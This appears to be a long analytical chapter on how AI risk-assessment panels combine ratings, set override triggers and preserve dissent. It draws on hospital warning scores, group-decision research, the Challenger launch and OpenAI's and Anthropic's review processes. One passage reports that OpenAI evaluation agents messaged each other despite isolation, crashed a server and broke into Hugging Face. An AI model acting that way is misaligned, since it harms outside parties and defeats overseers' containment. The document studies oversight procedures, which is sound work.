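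The threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose a miss costs £99 million. If the alarm leads to a review costing £1 million, the threshold is 1%. If it leads the company to withhold the model at a cost of £33 million, the threshold is 25%. A 10% probability of severe risk would justify reviewing the model but not withholding it.

Suppose that 1% of models are severely risky in a given domain, so the odds that a model is severely risky are 1 to 99 before anyone rates it. With the earlier error rates, an assessor gives a severe rating 40% of the time when the risk is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, so one severe rating multiplies the odds by eight. A lower rating from another assessor reduces the odds, multiplying them by 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

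| Severe ratings in the domain | Probability of a severe risk |
|---|---|
| None of five | 0.1% |
| One of five | 1.3% |
| Two of five | 14% |
| Three of five | 67% |

One severe rating barely changes the probability, because the four lower ratings nearly cancel it. That rating is still enough to justify the £1 million review, but withholding the model would take three severe ratings. So an organisation could sensibly let one assessor start a review and require several to agree before it blocks a release. These probabilities assume that the ratings are independent, so three severe ratings based on the same report would support a probability much lower than 67%.

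### Why the highest rating tends to be too high

Taking the highest of several uncertain ratings introduces an upward bias even if each rating is unbiased. Suppose a model's true level is 2 in all six domains, and assessors independently rate each domain correctly 80% of the time, one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time. The expected average is still 2.0 because the errors cancel. But a single upward error makes the highest rating 3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With twelve domains it is 72%.

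The bias is greatest when several domains are nearly tied at the top. In the running example, cyber misuse is three levels above every other domain, so a one-level error elsewhere can't change the result. The panel only needs to check whether the cyber rating is right.

### When several people can each block a release

The most extreme error can also decide the outcome when several people each hold a veto. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem in groups where any member can go ahead with an initiative alone, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Such a group will act too often, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the initiative's value. This can happen even when everyone is honest, unselfish and unbiased, because their estimates still differ.

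The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member can stop an initiative. One example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from a different estimate of the common good.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose the true value of releasing an AI model is positive and equal to one standard deviation of that error. A single assessor would wrongly judge the release harmful 16% of the time. If five assessors can each veto the release, there is a 58% chance that at least one will.

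Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their data and reasoning, discount their own judgement or defer to the group. An assessor considering a veto would discount their own judgement by asking what the release is probably worth given that everyone else supports it. In one version of the model, four people who can each act alone do best if they act only when their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The equivalent for a veto is to block only when the estimate is at least one standard deviation below zero. In their five-person model, a majority vote does almost as well as people who know the true value.

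These remedies only partly fit vetoes over AI releases. The model treats everyone's errors as similar in size, but one of the five assessors may be the only one who understands cyber attacks. If she discounts her view because four colleagues who don't understand them are unworried, the group loses its best estimate. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much historical progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them to defend people who act alone. A similar defence applies to a lone objector who sees a danger that others have missed.

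A mistaken veto is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release. A company that wrongly holds back a model can release it later, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't get them back. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can undo the action, and that it may offset an opposite bias. If several developers can build similar models, the most optimistic one may release first, so the original form of the curse produces too many releases across the industry. Some excess caution inside each company would then bring the total closer to the right number.

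### How people respond to the trigger

An assessor who knows that a 5 will stop a release, while a 4 means only extra paperwork, has a reason to choose 4 when in doubt. The American car-industry association had the same concern when it advised against a fixed cut-off for risk priority numbers. Suppose assessors who recognise a severe risk rate it lower half the time, so each one's chance of giving a 5 falls from 40% to 20%. The chance of detecting the risk then falls from 92% to 67% if one severe rating is enough, from 66% to 26% if two are needed, and from 32% to 6% if three are needed. Rules that require agreement lose the largest share of detections, because each assessor who avoids giving a 5 also leaves the others with less support.

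These numbers are hypothetical, and the behaviour would be hard to detect from outside, since a 4 lowered from a 5 looks the same as an honest 4. But an override at least narrows an auditor's search. If it is set at 5, only the ratings just below 5 need checking.

An organisation can also change the threshold. It learns most about whether its definition is sensible when a model comes close to meeting it, which is also when changing the definition would save it the most trouble. OpenAI's changes to its framework show how hard the motives are to judge. The company loosened the rule by dropping persuasion in 2025, but tightened it with new wording for Critical cyber capabilities. It rated Astra under that wording even though it had already promised a rewrite. These events do not show that OpenAI moved a threshold to escape the consequences, though it had the power to do so.

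If nearly every alarm they investigate is false, reviewers may also start to dismiss alarms without much thought, which doctors and nurses call alarm fatigue. This can cancel the benefit of a sensitive trigger. In the table of trigger rules, letting one assessor raise the alarm detects 92% of real risks, compared with 66% if two must agree. If false alarms lead reviewers to dismiss more than 28% of the real ones, the one-assessor rule finds fewer risks than the two-assessor rule would with attentive reviewers.

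### What hospitals learned from a single-sign trigger

Hospitals have tested a rule that combines a composite score with an override. The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, in 2012 to help staff notice when a patient is getting worse. Nurses give 0 to 3 points for each of six vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and up to 2 more if the patient needs oxygen. The College recommended that a doctor review the patient if the total reaches 5, or if any single sign scores 3.

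Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, measured what the single-sign trigger adds. They examined 942,887 sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, and checked whether each was followed within 24 hours by death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. At the time, the hospital required staff to call for help only when the total score reached 6, not when a single sign scored 3. The single-sign trigger therefore affected these patients' outcomes less than it would have in a hospital that already used it.

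In *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) did a similar analysis for the updated score, NEWS2, using about 100,000 admissions in Birmingham. They counted deaths and intensive care admissions, used the first score from each day of a stay, and left out patients whose doctors had decided against resuscitation. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) followed 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals. Most of the events they counted were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics for sepsis.

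| Study | Alerts from a total of 5 | Alerts with the single-sign trigger added | Detection from a total of 5 | Detection with the trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 220 a day | 307 a day | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 | 21,833 | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 523 | 879 | 30.3% | 35.7% |

The detection rates aren't comparable between hospitals, partly because Jarvis and colleagues counted an event as detected if any observation in the previous 24 hours would have raised an alert. When they took one random observation from each stay, detection was 70.5% without the trigger and 75.2% with it. But the trigger had a similar effect everywhere, increasing alerts by 40% to 68% and detection by 3 to 5 percentage points.

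In Portsmouth, this means about 1,000 extra calls to doctors for each extra event detected. In Birmingham, it means 8,040 extra alerts for 20 more events, or about 400 each. Lowering the required total from 5 to 4 would have found 50 more events for 12,691 extra alerts, or about 250 each. So a hospital willing to accept more alerts would have found more events per extra alert by lowering the total than by using the single-sign trigger. Pankhurst and colleagues also estimated that answering every alert, at an hour each, would take 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 occupied beds for a total of 5, and 11.0 with the trigger.

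Jarvis and colleagues found that patients with a total of 3, all from one sign, had roughly a quarter of the risk of patients with a total of 5, which explains the low yield. The guidance called for the same response to both groups because its designers had chosen the trigger by pragmatic consensus, not from data on risk. However, Portsmouth staff could always call for help if they were worried, and they may have been quicker to treat patients with one alarming sign. If so, they would have prevented some of the events and made the sign look less dangerous than it was.

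Other hospitals don't use a total and call an emergency team for any one extreme sign. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of the ability of the physiological components*, applied 44 sets of such criteria to 2.2 million sets of observations, also from Portsmouth. Some sets of criteria detected more events than a NEWS total of 7, but all of those produced more false alarms and more work. For every set of criteria, some cut-off on the total would have given a better balance. The researchers compared only the vital signs in each set, leaving out staff concern, seizures and a threatened airway, which can prompt a call under either system. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop or validate NEWS.

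The strongest case for a single-sign system comes from a federal hospital in North Chicago, where any of 14 warning signs brings staff to the bedside within ten minutes. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, examined 182 such calls. NEWS would have classed 87% of the patients as low-risk, yet 67% of all the patients moved to a higher level of care. The study's serious weakness is that it includes only patients for whom someone had already called, so it can't show how many sick patients the signs missed. Nearly half the triggering signs, including a general "condition of concern", had no equivalent in NEWS, so the wider list of signs may explain the result better than the absence of a total.

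*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* found that, among 1,586 emergency department patients, the single-parameter system had the strongest association with death, but neither it nor any cut-off on the total NEWS2 score predicted death well.

A total used alone can also miss many serious cases. Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 264 transfers in a Norwegian hospital in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*. In 38% of them, the patient's total had not reached 5 in the previous 24 hours. The missed patients included 13 of the 15 with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Vital signs may barely change in such cases, so a lower threshold for the total or a trigger based on a single sign might not have helped.

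Vital signs are all evidence about whether a patient is about to deteriorate, so adding their scores combines evidence. Cyber misuse and discrimination are separate harms, so the hospital studies don't show that a sum would handle them better than an override. The studies do show how much work a trigger can create when its designers haven't checked that one extreme sign is as dangerous as the total score that calls for the same response. Designers of AI triggers will struggle to make that check, because severe AI harms are too rare to count in this way. The hospital researchers also warn repeatedly of alarm fatigue, but none of these studies measures it.

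### Reducing the costs

Because ratings can be mistaken and the highest rating is biased upward, there should be a second check before the override takes effect. Suppose any one assessor can request the check, and the checkers reject 90% of mistaken concerns and confirm 95% of real ones. False alarms fall from 79% to 13%, the same rate as when two assessors must agree. But detection is 88%, compared with 66% under the two-assessor rule, because the checkers investigate the concern, whereas that rule only counts how many people noticed it. The drawback is that 79% of acceptable models go through a check.

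The checkers need fresh evidence, because if they reread the test report that produced the high rating, they will probably repeat its errors. Baeyens and colleagues similarly recommend that nurses immediately measure all the vital signs again after any single 3 on their score for frail patients. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) report in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* that some hospitals also let senior nurses stand down an alert, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan. The nurses can also call for help when the score is below the threshold.

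A stated standard of evidence makes it harder for assessors to avoid the top rating or to give it on a hunch. For example, a cyber rating of 5 might require that the model has carried out a working attack on a fully updated system and that a second team has reproduced it. An assessor who has both results can't easily give a 4. Jarvis and colleagues suggest more extreme cut-offs for single vital signs, perhaps at the point where one sign carries the same risk as a total score of 5 across all signs. But dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated won't meet a demanding standard, so the standard for starting a review should be lower than the one for the top rating.

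One assessor's mistaken veto does less harm if it starts a review in which the group decides the category. The organisation has to say what is allowed during the review, such as internal tests but no public release. It also has to set a deadline, because a review without one can become a ban without anyone having to justify it.

A scheduled review keeps a mistaken severe rating from lasting indefinitely, because the organisation must confirm or change the rating by a set date. When the organisation changes its definitions, it can announce a later date from which they will apply, and rate any model already under assessment by the old wording. At each review, it should count how many alarms proved real. If only one in a hundred did, an organisation has reason to make the trigger stricter if it considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it considers a miss 99 times as bad.

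## How committees reach consensus and how dissent is lost or kept

When one assessor's severe rating starts a review, a group usually has to finish it. The five assessors in the running example began with cyber ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 and agreed on a 5. Another panel with the same opinions could have settled on a 4 or a 3, depending on who spoke first, what the chair proposed and what the members counted as agreement.

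### A panel from evidence to sign-off

Staff first compile an evidence pack of test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, and send it to all five assessors. Compiling the pack gives staff a lot of influence, because assessors rarely ask about a test they have never heard of.

Each assessor then rates the six domains privately and writes down their reasons. Suppose the three who gave cyber misuse a 5 focused on a test in which the model broke into a fully updated server. The one who gave a 3 thought the testers had helped the model too much. The one who gave a 2 relied on another test, in which the model refused almost every harmful request.

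The chair shows everyone the ratings without names and spends most of the meeting on cyber misuse, where the ratings differ. One member explains that the testers removed the model's refusals in only an afternoon by retraining a copy. Another has checked how much help the testers gave and found a single hint about the network's layout. The assessors rate cyber misuse again, giving 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The chair proposes 5, nobody objects, and the panel records 5. An executive who wasn't at the meeting then approves or rejects the category.

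### Unanimity, majority and silence

After the second round, one assessor still prefers a 4. If consensus means unanimity, the panel has no result yet. If a majority is enough, it had a result before the discussion, since three of the five had already chosen 5. If consensus means that nobody objects, the result depends on whether the remaining dissenter objects aloud.

The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino calls this last procedure the rule of non-opposition. Someone makes a proposal, and it becomes the group's decision unless a member contests it. Pritzlaff-Scheele (2017), in *Between “Apparent Unanimity” and Majority Vote*, examines such decisions in committees and asks what the absence of open disagreement reveals about what the members think. It may reveal very little, because a silent member may agree, find the proposal tolerable, or want the meeting to end, and the minutes will not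 show which.

Non-opposition also gives the chair a lot of power. Suppose the first ratings were 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2, and the chair had proposed 4 as a fair compromise. All five members might have accepted it, although none of them had rated cyber misuse at 4. In a vote between 4 and 5, 5 would have won three to two. If the organisation's override applies only at 5, the compromise would have prevented it from taking effect.

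Unanimity can protect a dissenter or silence one, depending on what happens when members fail to agree. One worried assessor can block a model's release if release needs unanimous approval, but one unworried assessor can keep the model out of the top risk category if that placement needs unanimous support. An organisation that says it decides "by consensus" should therefore state what counts as agreement and what happens without it.

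### What discussion can add

A formula treats every 2 the same, whatever the reason for it. In the example, the 2 was based on a test of refusals, which stopped being a good reason once the assessor learned how easily someone could remove the refusals. Discussion can lower a rating in the same way. If the server in the alarming test had been missing two years of security updates, the three assessors who gave a 5 would have had to reconsider.

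A panel can also consider circumstances that a scoring scheme's designers did not foresee. For example, a hospital group may be about to connect the model to its internal network, so a successful attack would do more damage than the rating's definition covers.

Interactions between domains are another reason for the panel to talk. The example model scores 2 for loss of control, perhaps because it never left its test environment. An assessor who has just read about the break-in could ask whether the model was unable to leave or didn't try. The panel might then order another test before accepting the 2. A weighted sum would not prompt this question unless its designers had anticipated the combination.

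These benefits depend on members giving reasons that others can check. "I have a bad feeling about this model" may be worth following up, but it gives the other four members little to evaluate in a meeting.

### Facts that only one member knows

Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups share information in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, although the members together still had all the facts. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate.

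This arrangement is called a hidden profile. In the running example, suppose all five assessors know two reassuring facts: the model refuses most harmful requests, and its score on a public hacking test is ordinary. Three of them also each know a worrying fact that nobody else knows. The first knows that the model found a new flaw in a web browser, the second that it turned a flaw into a working attack, and the third that the attack works on updated machines. Each of these three sees two reassuring facts and one worrying one. Only the group as a whole has all three worrying facts, which matter much more in combination.

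Committees are less likely to discuss a fact that only one member knows, partly because fewer people can mention it. If each of five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Members also tend to repeat shared facts because others nod when they hear them.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more of the shared information than the unshared, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Most of these experiments used artificial tasks, often with students who had never worked together,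 and the researchers chose facts that would mislead each member. A real panel of specialists may do better, though its members are more likely to know different things.

OpenAI had several scattered warnings in 2026 before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's non-profit arm, compiled the details from the company's disclosures and other sources. In May, one OpenAI team noticed that agents meant to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. These events look more connected in hindsight than they did at the time, and nobody outside OpenAI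 knows whether any single committee was ever shown all of them.

### Conformity and polarisation

People also change their answers because of what others say. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the actors, even though the right answer was obvious. When one actor answered correctly, participants conformed far less. A dissenter on a panel can therefore help colleagues express their own doubts, even if those colleagues disagree with the dissenter's conclusion.

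Risk ratings are harder to judge than the lengths of lines, so committee members have better reasons to listen to each other and may also give way more easily. Suppose the assessors' private cyber ratings are the same 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2, and each assessor announces a rating halfway between their own and the average of those they have already heard.

| Order of speaking | Announced ratings | Average |
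|---|---|---|
| Least worried first | 2, 2.5, 3.6, 3.9, 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Most worried first | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3.4 | 4.5 |

In the first row, three of the five members believe the rating should be 5, but nobody says so. The chair could then sincerely report that no member considers the risk severe.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied about 500 mock juries of six people in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). Each juror first rated how severely they would punish a company, on a scale from 0 to 8, and the jury then agreed on a rating. The jury's rating tended to be lower than its median member's when the jurors' own ratings were low, and higher when they were high.

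A panel whose members start out mildly unconcerned may therefore end up less concerned without having learned anything. The same effect could explain the running example, where a mostly worried panel moved from an average of 4.0 to a 5. But two members can point to the facts that changed their minds, which counts against that explanation. If the record gave only the final 5, readers couldn't tell whether new facts or this effect had moved the panel.

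### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a conference call with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the night was well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

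NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's side left the line to confer. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

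Under the rule of non-opposition, that telephone conference ended in consensus. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know about the engineers' original objection. The dissent was lost when the managers voted without the engineers, and again when the result was reported to those officials.

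The evidence was also incomplete. The participants looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. If they had included the other flights, they would have seen that heat had damaged the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the popular account that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argues that engineers and managers had together come to accept damaged seals as normal over successive flights, and that the managers mostly followed NASA's usual rules that night. If she is right, braver engineers would not have been enough, because someone also needed to question the damage that everyone had come to accept. In both accounts, the burden of proof had shifted, so the engineers had to show that the launch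 was unsafe.

### Severe outcomes that nobody can quantify

Even without pressure to agree, a panel can lose a serious concern by reporting only what everyone accepts. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007).

Their main example was the Panel's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures excluded any future rapid acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a number. The report mentioned the exclusion, but readers remember numbers better than caveats, so the range looked like the limits of what could happen even though it covered only the part the models could handle.

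Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that once a basic consensus exists, a full account of the uncertainty, including the worst outcomes, is more useful to governments. They wanted the Panel to give more weight to evidence from outside the models and to use experts' individual judgements. The Panel's 2021 report did something similar. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of uncertainty about the ice sheets.

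An AI panel could easily repeat the earlier mistake. Suppose all five assessors agree that criminals will use the example model for fraud and small break-ins, and one also thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will use it to shut down a power grid. The others don't say she is wrong, but they can't estimate the probability themselves. If the panel reports only what all five agree on, readers will think the risk is manageable. A separate line for severe outcomes that some members consider possible would preserve her concern without implying that the whole panel shares it.

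### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the result

Majority votes can produce a puzzling result even when every voter is honest and well-informed. Suppose three assessors vote in an organisation that will restrict a model only if severe harm is possible and the model's safeguards are weak.

| Assessor | Severe harm possible? | Safeguards weak? | Restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
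| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel thinks, by separate two-to-one majorities, that severe harm is possible and that the safeguards are weak, but it also votes two to one against restricting the model. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and the court case described earlier has the same structure.

The chair may decide the outcome without realising it. The panel restricts the model if she takes the two questions in turn and announces what follows from the answers, but not if she begins by asking, "Does anyone think we need restrictions?" In the second case, minutes that record both the reasons and the conclusion will look contradictory to an outsider.

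Such cases need not be rare. If each of three assessors were equally likely to answer yes or no to each question, independently of the other answers, the conflict would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or 9%. With five assessors, the figure is 15%. Real assessors read the same evidence, so their answers would usually vary less.

Voting on the reasons, as suggested earlier, gives members a motive to misreport their views. The third assessor doesn't want restrictions. If she falsely says that the safeguards are strong, the panel finds them strong by two to one and she gets the result she prefers. Voting directly on the restriction removes this motive, but the result may contradict the panel's stated reasons. An organisation can choose the method in advance, and could also send a case to fuller review whenever the two methods disagree.

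### Procedures that protect dissent

Many organisations tell their staff to speak up. A panel will get more from procedures that work even when speaking up is uncomfortable.

A committee can help preserve dissent by having members write down their ratings and reasons before they hear anyone else's. Members may still conform later, but there will be a record of what they thought beforehand. If the ratings were 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 and the result is 3, somebody can ask why. The chair can also bring out hidden facts by asking each member for one piece of evidence that nobody else has mentioned.

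**Simultaneous voting.** Advisory committees of outside experts recommend whether the US Food and Drug Administration should approve a new medicine. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting because it was concerned that early votes influenced later ones. Members now vote at the same time, and then each states their vote and reasons for the public record. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later analysed votes under the old procedure and found signs that members had followed those who voted before them.

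In a Delphi study, experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, see a summary of what the others said, and can revise their answers in further rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts don't know which opinions came from prominent colleagues. They can still move towards the middle when they see where most of the group stands, so organisers should circulate the reasons as well as the averages.

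**Written dissent.** NASA's current project management rules give staff three options when a decision is made: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and the matter goes to a higher level of management. The middle option also usefully separates people who accept a decision from people who believe in it. Under such a rule, the officials who approved the Challenger launch should have received the engineers' objection in writing.

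If one member can force a fuller review, as suggested earlier, that member should have to name the domain and the evidence. People who did not sit on the panel should conduct the review, so that the dissenter does not face the same majority again.

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part. Members seem to discount objections from someone assigned to raise them.

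### A Delphi study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons given for them, and could change their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%). Except for a general question about their top concerns, the experts assessed only risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

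For severity, each expert distributed 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. An expert who thought a risk would probably be minor but might be disastrous could give 70 points to "minor" and 10 to "catastrophic". With a single rating, that expert could have reported only one part of this opinion.

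The difference shows in the five risks with the highest average severity, on the assumption that nobody takes additional measures against them:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
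| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The average severity ratings are almost identical, but the experts judged catastrophe more than 1.5 times as likely from dangerous capabilities as from false information. The uncertainty ranges for these two likelihoods overlap slightly, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, a panel that reported only average severity would have hidden most of it.

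The percentages are averages over experts, which can hide disagreement. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, 30%, 8%, 1% and 1%, their average is 20%, the same as if all five had said 20%. The median is 8%. An average still reflects the view of one very worried expert. If the expert who said 60% had said 100%, the average would rise to 28%, while the median would stay at 8%.

Saeri and colleagues reported disagreement on severity instead of declaring a consensus. The experts differed sharply over how many points to give the catastrophic level, and differed more over risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI and concentration of power. Three rounds of written discussion did not remove this disagreement, and further discussion may never do so without new evidence.

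The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The researchers counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and over 60% were exactly on it. Before its discussion, the panel in the running example would have failed both tests, with three of its five cyber ratings on the median and the other two more than a point away. The experts in the study agreed far more often about extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group when the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". A moderate median may therefore reflect disagreement among the experts rather than a shared belief that the risk is moderate.

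Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. Better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, but not whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, because that depends on how people think about responsibility. A panel that separates the two can order more tests to resolve factual disputes and pass the others to whoever has the authority to make value judgements.

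The figures are not reliable forecasts. Many of the experts work on AI risk, some volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming that organisations take sensible precautions. The format may explain part of this, since people who spread 100 points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty.

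### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

AI developers rely on much smaller panels of their own employees to assess their products. OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in 2023 to bring together expertise from across the company. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate.

The group has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

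The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms and may be reappointed. OpenAI says this combines continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also makes members depend on the people they may have to contradict. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The framework doesn't require the group to record minority opinions. If four members accept a model's safeguards and the only cyber specialist doesn't, the chief executive may see a recommendation to release and never learn who objected. Staff can raise concerns under a separate policy, but that takes more courage than adding a written dissent to the group's recommendation.

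The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advised readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leadership wants. It also expressed doubt that the advisory group, the committee or the board would object, or would succeed if they did.

Later evidence counts partly against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that the committee's requests for more information had caused other delays and that it had met no pushback. So the board's committee can slow a release, but the testimony doesn't show whether it would prevail in a serious conflict, or how often the leadership has rejected the advisory group's advice. Because the committee consists of part-time board members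 and has no dedicated staff that outsiders know of, as Not For Private Gain points out, it mostly sees what the company shows it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian rules, contains two provisions that help preserve doubt. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A dissenter's argument could often be recorded there, for example as "this assumes that nobody can remove the refusals". The framework also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If a panel follows that practice, a disagreement over the evidence leads to the stricter category.

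When OpenAI described its stage-by-stage safety reviews in November 2026, it was vaguer about the advisory group's role, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may just be casual wording in a blog post, but if OpenAI meant it literally, some decisions could bypass the group.

### The reported split of OpenAI's preparedness team

A committee also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. In OpenAI's original design, a Preparedness team ran and coordinated the evaluations and sent regular reports to the advisory group. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks.

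TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes a statement from OpenAI denying that it disbanded the team. The company says the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether to call this a disbandment, since OpenAI also describes responsibility as divided by subject.

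When separate teams assess separate domains, nobody may combine their findings. The cyber team may know that a model can escape from a test environment, while the self-improvement team knows that the same model can retrain copies of itself. Each team could rate its own domain correctly without seeing the combination, so the division of work creates a hidden profile. The advisory group or the head of safety could still put the two facts together if both facts reached them.

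There is also a reasonable case for the division. As TNW notes, a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may hear about problems sooner and get them fixed more easily, but they may also find it harder to tell close colleagues that a model isn't ready.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has used surveys of its employees as evidence for threshold decisions. In the February 2026 system card (safety test report) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company had to judge whether the model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The model scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey, in which none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

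Employees who use a model every day notice weaknesses that a test misses, such as losing track of a week-long project. If they answer a survey alone, they also avoid the pressure of a meeting. But 16 respondents is a small sample. If one in six of the company's researchers believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of that size would include none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also know that a yes could bring their employer costly safeguards and delay a release.

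People may interpret "replace a researcher" differently, so a company running such a survey may want to check what the worried respondents meant. Checking only their answers can understate the concern. Suppose that 4 of 16 respondents say yes, 12 say no, and a quarter of each group misunderstood the question. If the company follows up only with those who said yes, one changes their answer and the count falls to 3. If it follows up with everyone, three of those who said no also change their answers, and the count rises to 6.

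## Evidence on whether formulas or expert judgement classify better

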